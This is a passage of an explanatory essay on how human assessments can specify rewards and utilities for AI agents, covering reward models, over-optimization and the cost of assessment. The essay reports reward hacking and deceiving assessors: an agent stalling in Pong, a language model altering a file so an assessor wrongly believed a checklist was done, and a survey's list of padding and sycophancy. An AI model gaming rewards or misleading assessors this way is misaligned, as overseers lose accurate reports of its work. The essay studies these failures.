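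The conversion doesn't change any average. If 100 evenings produce the same history, including the crash, and the vase breaks in 20 of them, giving every evening a utility of 0.8 yields a total of 80, the same as giving 1 to the 80 evenings when the vase survives and 0 to the other 20. But this requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows and which vary from house to house. In a home with a clumsy cat, the same crash might make a broken vase 60 per cent likely, and the same history would then have a utility of 0.4. People who assess histories directly therefore combine their values and their guesses about hidden events in a single number. If their guesses are wrong, a reward function fitted to their answers will be wrong too, even if they know exactly how much they value the vase.

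### Converting rewards into utilities and back

A utility function over histories assigns one number to a complete history, such as everything the agent did and saw in one evening, while a reward function assigns a number at every step. In the most general case, each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. *Utility versus Reward function* explains when one kind of function can replace the other.

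Rewards and utilities are interchangeable if the agent will stop after a known number of steps. Adding up the rewards along each complete history gives a utility. To turn a utility into rewards, the essay fixes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and sets each reward equal to the change in expected utility, assuming the agent follows that policy from then on. Suppose the expected utility of an evening is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.7 when the robot clears the sink, and falls to 0.4 when it chips a plate, after which the evening ends. The rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. They total −0.1, the final utility minus the 0.5 expected at the start. That starting figure is the same however the evening goes, so the total reward ranks all courses of behaviour correctly.

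The equivalence is only partial if the agent might run forever. Every bounded reward function with discounting still corresponds to a bounded utility function, but converting a bounded utility function into rewards can fail. For example, suppose utility is 1 if the robot never opens the oven and 0 if it ever does, and the fixed policy eventually opens it. Expected utility is then 0 after every history, so all the rewards are 0 and the robot gains nothing by leaving the oven shut. In other cases the conversion works but produces rewards that grow without limit. All these results assume that the agent calculates probabilities perfectly.

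Converting utilities to rewards changes what people have to know but doesn't reduce the number of assessments. Rewards for every history of up to ten steps take 64 + 64² + … + 64¹⁰ numbers, about 1.6 per cent more than utilities for the complete histories alone. The essay suggests that utilities are more useful when people know which outcomes they want, and rewards are more useful when people know which moves are good but not where those moves should lead.

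### What rewards for single steps cannot express

If each reward depends only on the latest step, and there are 64 kinds of step, the reward function needs 64 numbers instead of 10¹⁸. This kind of reward function, called *Markov*, is standard in reinforcement learning. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) focus on it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, partly because they doubt that anyone could learn rewards over full histories, whose number grows so fast with their length.

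They prove that some tasks have no Markov reward function. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. Another has the same structure as the following kitchen rule. The robot wipes the counter and then the floor, each with a red or a blue cloth, and it must not use the same cloth for both. Call the rewards for the counter c(red) and c(blue), and those for the floor f(red) and f(blue). The two good evenings have these returns:

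c(red) + f(blue) and c(blue) + f(red)

The two bad evenings have these:

c(red) + f(red) and c(blue) + f(blue)

Each pair contains all four rewards once, so both pairs add up to the same total. The bad evenings therefore score the same on average as the good ones, whatever the rewards are.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are in small simulated environments, most of them with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any Markov reward function made exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such function. They also found that a task may have a reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them, so the designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

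A slightly longer memory solves the cloth problem. If the description of the current state includes the colour of the cloth the robot used on the counter, the reward for the floor can depend on that colour. The household then has to set six rewards instead of four, which is still far less work than assessing every history.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly when Markov rewards are enough. They start from a person's preferences between lotteries over histories and assume the usual conditions of expected utility theory. They then add a further condition, about what happens when the same first step t comes before two different histories. The step may shrink the difference in value between the histories by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which must be the same for every pair. It may not reverse the difference. Preferences satisfy all these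 conditions if and only if utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the first step.

The cloth rule violates the added condition. After a red cloth on the counter, the household prefers a blue one on the floor, and after a blue cloth it prefers a red one. The first step reverses the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. Something similar happens whenever an early event changes which later events people want. For instance, a second dinner is worth much less to people who have just eaten.

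A household whose preferences meet the condition has to set only two numbers for each kind of step, a reward and a factor, which makes 128 numbers in the ten-step kitchen. A household whose preferences don't meet it can still have a reward function if each reward is the change in utility from the latest step. But Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating such a reward generally requires perfect memory of everything that came before, which the agent and anyone watching it may not have. As with additive utilities, the count is this small only if the condition holds, and people can test the condition in only a few cases.

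### When the history leaves out what matters

A full history of what the agent did and saw can be far too large to assess and still lack the information needed to judge how good the situation is. A simple example of missing information is a reward function that scores one camera picture at a time. Even an ideally wise judge could not say how good a black picture is, because the lights may be off or somebody may have covered the lens. A picture of an injured person may be real or fake. The reward function has to give the same score to all the worlds that produce the same picture, however much they differ in value. This limits what the scores can express. How a trained agent would behave is a separate question, since rewards in training shape an agent's habits and need not become its goal.

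Longer records help because they can explain an observation, as when the history shows that the robot's picture is black because it put a cloth over its own lens. But some worlds differ in value and produce the same complete history. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay on agents that can't perceive their own rewards, gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She may save a life without ever observing any sign of it.

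In the extreme case, the agent can act for a million steps without learning which action is right. The essay describes a problem with two hypotheses. Under one, the agent should always take the first action, and under the other, it should always take the second, but its observations are the same either way. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, as Everitt and Hutter do with utility, makes this ignorance look harmless. If the right action earns 1, the wrong one earns 0 and both hypotheses are equally probable, both actions have the same expected reward of one half, even though an agent that knew which was right would earn 1 every time.

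The essay therefore considers only rewards that depend on differences an agent could detect in principle. It proves that for every such reward function, some experiment gives an estimate that is correct on average. The experiment may have drawbacks. In one example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a box with a shuttered window. Opening the shutter shows the metal but also sets off machinery that ruins it. The agent can open the shutter now and then to find out which lever movements work, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to preserve what it makes. Asking a person is another such experiment. Somebody in the next room could tell the kitchen robot at once whether the vase has survived.

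That works because the person sees something the robot doesn't. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by defining the designer's preferences over the designer's own observations, which may include more than the agent's. Assessors can also see less than the agent. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The assessors watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was merely between the ball and the camera.

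Lang and Forré distinguish the features a stretch of behaviour has from those an assessor believes it has. They assume that the behaviour's true value is a weighted sum of its features, as in the simplest case of the last section, and that the assessor's score applies the same weights to the believed features. An engineer who knows what the assessors believe can therefore still recover the weights. If the assessors believed that the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they like grasping.

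This fails when no assessment reflects a feature. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person scores four pieces of code. One has a security flaw, but the person believes that none of them do. An engineer then can't tell from the scores how much the person minds security flaws. A reward function that gives extra points for flaws fits the scores as well as one that deducts points, and the engineer might end up with the former. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw that the person does notice, removes the ambiguity. But the engineer has to know which flaws the person noticed, and Lang and Forré accept that such exact knowledge may be unrealistic.

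Showing people the full history wouldn't have helped with the code, because the person already had all of it in front of them. Lang and Forré treat being unable to judge something as a separate obstacle from being unable to see it. In their example of an attempted mathematical proof, an assessor may see every line and still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct. A longer record gives people access to more information, but they could misunderstand that too.

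### Compressing histories into states

Most of a history is irrelevant to any particular purpose, and engineers have long tried to discard that part automatically. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, studies functions that assign each history to a *state*, a summary of what matters in it, so that histories not worth telling apart share a state. In chess against an opponent who always plays the same way, the current position is a sufficient summary. For moving objects, two successive positions are enough, since they give the speed. In a series of independent drug trials, only the number of each result matters. Hutter writes that keeping the whole history is "always sufficient but not very useful", because an agent can hardly learn anything from situations that never recur.

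The number of assessments depends heavily on the choice of summary. Suppose that in the kitchen, as in the drug trials, only the number of times each kind of step occurs matters, not the order. The 10¹⁸ histories of ten steps then fall into about 620 billion groups, still far too many to assess. If only the current readings of the four sensors matter, there are 16 groups, which a household could assess in eight minutes.

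Hutter wants a program to find the summary by itself, by choosing the set of states that gives the shortest total record of the agent's past. With too few states, the agent can't predict its rewards well and recording them takes a lot of space, but too many states take up a lot of space themselves. The summary with the shortest record should also be the one that lets the agent predict future rewards from its current state and action.

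This method needs the rewards from the start. Hutter's agent receives them from its environment along with its observations, and he insists that the summary leave them unchanged because they define what is relevant. The method becomes circular when the rewards are supposed to come from human judgments. An engineer wants to group histories so that people have fewer to assess, but needs people's assessments to know which histories belong together.

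Observations alone can't determine which details a summary should keep. Hutter gives the example of small details in a picture, which are irrelevant to someone driving a car but can make a huge difference in price to someone buying a painting, who has to tell an original from a copy. Only a summary that keeps everything is sure to retain every feature that might turn out to be interesting, as he says, but keeping everything defeats the purpose of summarizing.

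An engineer could start with assessments of some histories and group the rest accordingly. But the grouping could omit an important distinction because it made no difference in the histories people assessed. If the hob was never on when the robot put down a towel, the position of the towel will look irrelevant. The engineer will then group a towel on the hob with a towel on the counter, and a later assessment of one will count for both, even when the hob is on.

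### Transcripts of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by writing text, including commands to search the web, run code or edit files. The transcript of its work is a history in the formal sense. The actions are the messages and commands the agent writes, and the observations are the user's instructions and whatever the commands return. Developers therefore already have complete histories of their agents, and people already assess them.

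The number of possible transcripts is far larger than the number of situations in the kitchen example. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* averaged about 65,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³²⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of that length. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still too many for people to assess. If an agent had only two sensible ways to continue after every hundred tokens, it could still produce about 2⁶⁵⁰ transcripts, or more than 10¹⁹⁵.

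A single transcript also takes a long time to read. At three-quarters of a word per token, 65,000 tokens make about 49,000 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take nearly three and a half hours and cost about $68 at $20 an hour. Code and raw search results take longer to read than ordinary prose. In the 20 to 30 minutes per record that *Counsel* reports, a person could read at most about a seventh of such a transcript.

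Developers can save time by showing assessors only the agent's final answer, but then the assessors may not notice how the agent arrived at it. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a language model altered a file without the knowledge of a simulated assessor, which then believed that the model had completed a checklist. A full transcript would record such a change, but the reader would have to find it among tens of thousands of other words. Some consequences don't appear in the transcript at all. If an agent sends an email that upsets its recipient, and the recipient doesn't reply, the transcript is the same as if the email had been welcome.

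## Training a reward model on a sample of assessed situations

People can't assess every history the kitchen robot might produce, let alone every possible transcript of a language-model agent. Engineers therefore usually ask people to assess a sample of situations and train a function, called a *reward model*, to predict their assessments of the rest. The reward model is usually a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The agent then learns from the model's predictions instead of from people, because a computer can score millions of situations cheaply.

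### From comparisons to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularized a procedure with four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the computer records what it does.
2. The computer picks pairs of short segments from the recordings. A person watches each pair and chooses the better segment, calls it a tie or declines to compare them.
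3. The computer adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the choices people have made so far.
4. The agent trains to collect as much predicted reward as possible, and the cycle begins again.

The third step needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two segments. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 is then

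P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. If the reward model gives 3 to a clip of the robot stacking plates and 2 to a clip of it wiping the counter, the formula predicts that people will choose the plates 73 per cent of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

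To fit the model, the computer calculates a penalty for each comparison, equal to −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the household chooses the plates and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if it chooses the counter. The computer then changes the parameters in many small steps to reduce the total penalty.

The formula assumes that people make fewer mistakes when two situations are further apart in value, so their comparisons can be used to estimate that distance as well as which situation is better. Under the plain formula, people almost never make mistakes when the difference is large, so Christiano and colleagues had to modify it by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. A different assumption about mistakes would have led to different distances.

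### Simulated robots and video games

In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, spending three to five seconds on each pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents needed only 700 comparisons per task to do nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, some agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

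The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari experiment cost about $25. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

An Atari screen can show so many different pictures that 5,500 comparisons cover almost none of the possible situations. The comparisons were enough because the tasks had a simple structure. The true rewards for the robots, for example, were simple functions of distances, positions and speeds. The experiments show that a network can learn a simple rule from few comparisons, but they are weak evidence that it could learn a complicated one.

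Clip length also affected how much work people had to do. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and comparing single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Even the shortest clips took people some time to understand. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length beyond which the time per judgment rose in proportion to clip length.

### Where the features come from

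Nobody told these reward models which features of the game mattered. Each layer of a neural network calculates new quantities from those in the layer before, and the last layer typically adds up the final set with weights:

r(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_d f_d(x)

This is the weighted sum from the simplest case of utility, except that training determines the features f₁, f₂ and so on as well as the weights. If the network starts with random parameters, the comparisons have to supply enough information to determine both.

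*Pretraining* supplies many features before people assess any situations. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which is easier if it can distinguish polite replies from rude ones and working code from faulty code. Developers then replace the part that predicts words with one that outputs a single score, and train the result on comparisons. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one participant expects that pretraining would give an AI a roughly human concept of happiness without any labelled examples. If so, people's assessments would mainly have to show which existing features matter.

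Comparisons may not show why people preferred one answer to another. If people in the sample usually preferred the longer of two answers because it was more thorough, a reward model can fit their choices by rewarding length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding answers, agreeing with the user and making up reasoning among the ways language models raise their scores without improving their answers.

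Even with pretraining, developers of language models use far more comparisons than the researchers did in 2017. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of answers and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. At 30 seconds per pair, people would need about 217,000 hours to judge those 26 million, at a cost of $4.3 million if they earned $20 an hour. Human assessors checked only a small part of them, and AI models handled most of the rest. The numbers are probably larger than in 2017 partly because people ask chatbots about almost anything, whereas each reward model in 2017 covered a single task.

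### How many comparisons an improvement takes

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on what a given number of comparisons can achieve, and the number of possible situations does not appear in it. They imagine a language model that can give any of n responses. The true rewards of the responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and are unrelated, so judging one response reveals nothing about any other. People make M comparisons, and the developers use them to improve the model. The *gain* is the amount by which the average true reward of its responses rises. It cannot exceed

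σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request.

The formula does not include n because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developers know nothing about the others. They can at most make the model choose the best of those 2M responses, or the best of the 2pM that are relevant. The formula follows because the highest of m random draws from a bell curve is roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the average.

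If developers restrict how far the model may move from its original behaviour, the gain also cannot exceed σ√(2K), where K is that distance measured as the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For example, if the model now always gives an answer that it originally gave once in a thousand tries, K is ln 1000, or about 6.9. The table shows what both limits imply when every response is relevant to every request.

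| Gain, in standard deviations | Minimum number of comparisons | Minimum divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1,490 | 8 |
| 5 | about 134,000 | 12.5 |
| 6 | about 33 million | 18 |

The real numbers are higher. Aouad and colleagues' method for coming close to the limit compares every pair of responses in a fixed set, so it makes far more comparisons than there are responses.

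A few thousand comparisons can yield a large gain, even though the responses are unrelated, because the model only has to find some good responses among those that people compared. This is easier than calibration, since the model can ignore the rest. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on the size of the gain instead of the number of situations, and each additional standard deviation of gain requires far more comparisons than the one before.

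Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human assessors. The model compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. A curve of the predicted shape accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the true reward and fitted better than curves in which the gain grows in proportion to M or its square root.

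### Why a small average error can do great harm

A reward model can score nearly every option correctly and still lead an agent to do something terrible. Suppose the kitchen robot can spend an evening in 10,000 ways. The household values 9,999 of them between 0 and 10, and the reward model scores all of these correctly. In the remaining one, the robot throws all the plates in the bin, which the household values at −50. The reward model gives this evening 12, the highest score of any, because the sink ends up empty.

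The average error is 62/10,000, or 0.0062. An engineer who checks 1,000 of the possible evenings at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding no error. If the robot chose at random each evening, it would throw the plates away about once every 27 years. But the robot chooses the evening with the highest score, so it throws them away every time.

Underrating a situation would do little damage. If the model gave a score of 2 to an evening worth 10, the robot would choose another evening that was nearly as good. Choosing the highest score favours situations that the model overrates, and the more options the robot can compare, the more likely it is to find one.

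Small random errors are less dangerous than this. Suppose the utilities of 1,000 options follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors follow the same curve independently. On average, the option with the highest score will appear to be 4.6 above the mean, but half of that is error. The household therefore gets an option 2.3 above the mean, while the best option would be 3.2 above it. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* reports theorems in which selecting more strongly for a high score keeps increasing utility, provided that extreme errors are rare enough compared with extreme utilities. Another commenter objects that the errors of a misspecified reward function are not independent of utility, and that the reward function and utility may be almost unrelated outside the training data.

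Everitt and Hutter prove a bound that shows which errors count:

true value ≥ expected utility by the agent's own measure − misalignment

The true value is the utility that the designer can expect from the agent's behaviour. Misalignment is the average size of the difference between the agent's utility function and the designer's, with both on a common scale. The average weights each history by its probability under the agent's behaviour. The proof uses the fact that the averages of two quantities can't be further apart than the quantities are on average.

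For the robot with the plates, the agent's own measure gives 12 and the misalignment is 62, so the true value is at least 12 − 62 = −50, which is exactly what the household gets. The average error of 0.0062 describes a robot that acts at random and is irrelevant to this one. The bound is difficult to use because the engineer has to know how the agent will behave to measure its misalignment, and that behaviour depends on the reward model. The true value can also be higher than the bound. Everitt and Hutter observed in 2018 that most AI systems had poorly aligned reward functions but were still useful because they were not capable enough to exploit them.

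In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the beginning of training, so people did not assess the agent's new behaviour as it learned. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, and the agent had moved away from the situations people had judged. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

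Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Zhu and others in which a good fit also does not guarantee good behaviour. When the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard method approaches the right weights as comparisons accumulate, but an agent trained on the estimated reward can still fail. An agent trained on a more pessimistic estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant situations well enough.

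### Measurements of over-optimization

*Over-optimization* is the decline in true reward that occurs when an agent pursues a flawed reward model too hard. Leo Gao and others measured it in experiments that Aouad and colleagues take as their starting point. A fixed reward model replaced the human assessors, so the researchers knew the "true" reward of every answer. They trained a language model against a second reward model that imitated the first. The true reward at first rose with the square root of the divergence K, but beyond a certain point it fell while the second model's scores kept rising.

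Gao and others found no clear rule for how this point depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derive a rule in which the divergence K should be about ln(pM). If people make ten times as many comparisons, developers can therefore usefully let the agent diverge only about 2.3 units further from its original behaviour.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, performance declines in a similar way under direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Some methods reduce the decline, for example by combining several reward models or lowering the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about.

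Test scores are also an unreliable guide to how a reward model will perform in training. RewardBench, a standard test, measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on seven other tests did not consistently improve. They cite studies in which the scores correlated weakly or even negatively with the quality of language models trained with the reward models. One of their larger models scored 93.7 on RewardBench but only 70.6 on a test based on real human preferences.

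All the measurements of over-optimization described here used an AI system in place of people. They show how an agent exploits the difference between a reward model and the function that produced its training data. They can't detect any further difference between people's answers and their utility.

### When people reward the means

People often judge a situation by what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can ruin a reward model no matter how many comparisons people make. Its example has three states, which could describe a kitchen robot that cooks to order.

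The robot waits until somebody orders a meal, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening at each step. Waiting is worth 0 per step to the household, and cooking is worth −1 because of the heat and noise. Serving the meal is worth 100, and the robot then goes back to waiting. The best policy is to cook for one step and then serve, which averages 0.97 per step. The worst is to cook forever, which averages −1.

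Suppose the reward model is right about waiting and serving but gives cooking a reward of 5, because the people who watched the clips were pleased to see dinner on the way. The robot then never serves dinner, because cooking forever earns 5 per step, while serving each meal and waiting a long time for the next order earns only about 1.03 per step on average. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough.

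They also prove that the standard method can produce such a mixture. The proof assumes that people compare single steps from the same starting point and count the reward they expect in the future as well as the reward they have just seen. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, their choices depend only on the reward in the clip. With unlimited comparisons, the method therefore learns the expected future reward as if it were the reward for being in that state. In the kitchen example, this makes the robot cook forever whenever a meal is worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips yield a blend of present and future reward, which the researchers expect to be harmful too.

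Christiano and colleagues had noticed the same tendency and thought it might be an advantage. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, their simulated robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggested that the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes a task easier to learn. Whether this helps or harms depends on whether the agent can collect that reward repeatedly without finishing the task. In 2018, other researchers trained an agent to play the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which it has to pass a ladder to get a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

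The theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues have not proved a general version. They expect problems where an agent can rarely reach the most valuable states but can stay indefinitely in states that lead to them.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose changing the formula instead of collecting more answers. They assume that a person scores a clip by adding up two things:

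score = reward during the clip + reward the person expects afterwards

A computer then fits both parts to the comparisons and trains the agent only on the reward. For example, somebody may like to see a chess program capture the opponent's queen only because it makes winning more likely. The new formula can attribute this preference to the expected future, so the reward is only for winning. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned reward function is correct even if the person has false beliefs about what will happen next. They assume that a reward function can represent the person's preferences, and that the person judges every clip using consistent expectations of what would follow.

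### How much information a safe reward function needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer has to tell a very capable agent to prevent a disaster. The designer fixes a reward function for outcomes in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and does whatever maximizes that reward.

The definition of a catastrophe is based on a comparison of two ignorant agents. One knows nothing about the world or what people want, like a robot with random settings that falls over and lies on the floor. It achieves little but leaves things roughly as they are. The other understands the world perfectly and maximizes a random reward function, so it rearranges everything for no purpose that anyone cares about. On a scale where the best outcome is 1, the second agent typically produces a value close to 0, while the first does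 much better. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold v set between these two values.

The main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about people's true preferences that a reward function must contain to keep the expected value at or above v:

bits ≥ D(v, b) / p

Here b is slightly above the value a random goal achieves. D(v, b) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities v and b. The number p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring that outcome about, as judged before anyone knows how the world works.

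For example, if v = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one in a billion chance of being attainable, the designer has to supply about 4 billion bits. A comparison with two possible answers provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. At 30 seconds each and $20 an hour, this would cost about $660 million. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement for a realistic coding agent would be far higher, since describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

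The designer needs to identify many safe outcomes because nobody knows in advance which ones the agent will be able to reach. If each safe outcome has probability p of being reachable, the designer has to identify about 1/p of them to find one that is. The total number of outcomes doesn't appear in this formula.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent maximizes its reward perfectly and that the values of outcomes are unrelated to one another and to which outcomes are attainable. If human values have a compact structure, the values of different outcomes are related, which violates one of these assumptions. Marklund and colleagues partly address this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that the requirement remains just as large if the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances.

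This argument depends on the groups. Suppose one recognizable group contains the outcomes in which life goes on much as before, these outcomes are acceptable, and the agent can bring about at least one of them 90 per cent of the time. The requirement in the example then drops from 4 billion bits to between 4 and 5 bits. A reward function that recognized only this group would be safe but wouldn't give the agent any reason to do anything useful.

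Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a little information can be useful if the agent is less powerful. Under a mild condition, there is some reward function and some limit on how hard the agent pursues it that together lead to better results than the useless robot achieves. This agrees with the experiments on over-optimization, where moderate training improved the answers and further training made them worse. The theorem about catastrophe doesn't apply if people keep correcting the reward function while the agent acts, which the researchers suggest as a possible way to avoid catastrophe.

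### Right everywhere, or only where the agent goes

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses how accurate a reward model has to be. One participant says it can be slightly wrong but must be "approximately-correct everywhere". In this view, the danger comes from regions where the model's scores bear no relation to what people want. The other participant replies that some situations are too unlikely to matter, but largely accepts the point for powerful AI systems, because nobody can predict which situations they will create.

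Everitt and Hutter's bound supports the reply, since it doesn't count errors about histories that the agent's behaviour never produces. An engineer doesn't need to know how bad a flooded kitchen would be, as long as the model scores a flood low enough that the robot never causes one. The first participant makes a similar exception for situations where both the score and the true utility are very low. This exception is weaker when the agent takes risks, because if the score for a broken vase is low but not low enough, the robot will accept too high a chance of breaking it.

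How accurate the reward model must be therefore depends on what the agent can do. If a robot can only move dishes between a sink and a cupboard, people can assess most kinds of situation it will cause. A robot that can order goods, hire people and write software can reach situations that no one thought to include in the sample. For that robot, making the model right wherever the agent can go is almost as hard as making it right everywhere.

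Assessing the agent's behaviour as it trains keeps the sample close to the situations the agent encounters. But it can't correct errors that people make consistently, such as rewarding the means rather than the end or approving of work that only looks good. One participant in the dialogue suggests that a trillion examples of happy people might specify every aspect of happiness that matters. The other replies that where people's ratings differ from their happiness, an AI system gets more reward by pursuing the ratings, so training favours pursuing ratings even if the system understands happiness well.

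Feedback during training also comes after the agent has acted. In Pong this did no harm, because the only result was an endless rally and the researchers could start again. But if a kitchen robot's reward model overrates a towel on a hot hob, the robot may put one there and start a fire before people can assess the situation.

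## Choosing which situations to assess

Some assessments are much more useful than others. The reward model in the last section overrated only one evening in 10,000, when the kitchen robot throws the plates away. Random checks would probably miss that evening, but an engineer who asks about the one with the highest score will find it immediately. In *active learning*, a program picks the examples that people label. For reward functions, the aim is to reach the same accuracy with fewer assessments, or to use a fixed number of them where they matter most.

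### When a question is worth its cost

The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer improves the expected result of a decision. A robot should ask a question if this value outweighs the burden of asking it.

Under reward functions A and B from the first section, leaving the kitchen untouched is worth 0, but tidying has an expected return of 8 under A and −10 under B, which penalizes a broken vase more heavily. Suppose the robot gives each function a probability of one half and interrupting the owner subtracts 1 point.

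If the robot doesn't ask, tidying has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−10) = −1, so it should leave the kitchen alone and get 0. If it asks and the owner answers correctly, it gets 8 by tidying when A is right and 0 by leaving the kitchen alone when B is right, for an average of 4. The answer adds 4 and asking subtracts 1, so the robot should ask.

If the robot gives A another probability p, the expected value of tidying is 18p − 10, which is positive when p is above 5/9. A correct answer is then worth 8p if p is below 5/9 and 10(1 − p) if it is above. This is more than the 1 point lost by asking when p is between 12.5 and 90 per cent. Outside that range the robot should act on its best guess. If it expects to face the same decision 100 times, the answer is worth 100 times as much and asking still loses only 1 point, so the robot should ask unless it is about 99.9 per cent sure. The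 same rule applies to a robot that stops mid-task to ask for help.

An answer is worth less if the owner may be mistaken. If the owner is wrong one time in five, it is worth 2.2 instead of 4. If the owner is wrong 45 per cent of the time, one answer is worth nothing, because an answer in favour of A raises the probability of A only to 55 per cent. That is just below 5/9, so the robot would leave the kitchen alone whichever answer it got. But two such answers are together worth about 0.2, because if both favour A, its probability rises to 60 per cent. A program that calculates the value of only one question at a time can therefore stop asking too early.

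### Paying to see a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that incurs a fixed penalty each time it observes a reward. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward, which it earns either way. Its goal is to maximize total reward minus total penalties. In a clinical trial, for example, the rewards might be patients' outcomes, which doctors can measure only with expensive tests.

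In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and it sees a round's reward only if it accepts a penalty. The best strategy is to accept the penalty for some number of rounds and then stop permanently. A round in which the agent doesn't see the reward teaches it nothing and leaves fewer rounds in which information could be useful, so if seeing the reward wasn't worth the penalty before, it isn't now. Finding the exact stopping point takes on the order of n^(2K) calculation steps for K options and n rounds, even if each reward is just success or failure. For six options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10⁴⁸ steps.

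Krueger and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts, but they reject the greedy method of valuing one query at a time because a single result rarely changes which option looks best. Their own rule estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent queries if the total fee for these queries is less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the other methods, but it was more reliable when the fee changed.

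The fee makes an agent's worst-case *regret*, meaning what it loses compared with always choosing the best option, grow faster. In ordinary problems of this kind, worst-case regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, but with a fee it grows like the number of rounds to the power 2/3. Ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 against 10,000 after a million rounds. If two options are nearly equal, trying the worse one adds very little to an ordinary agent's regret, but an agent with a fee loses the full fee on every comparison.

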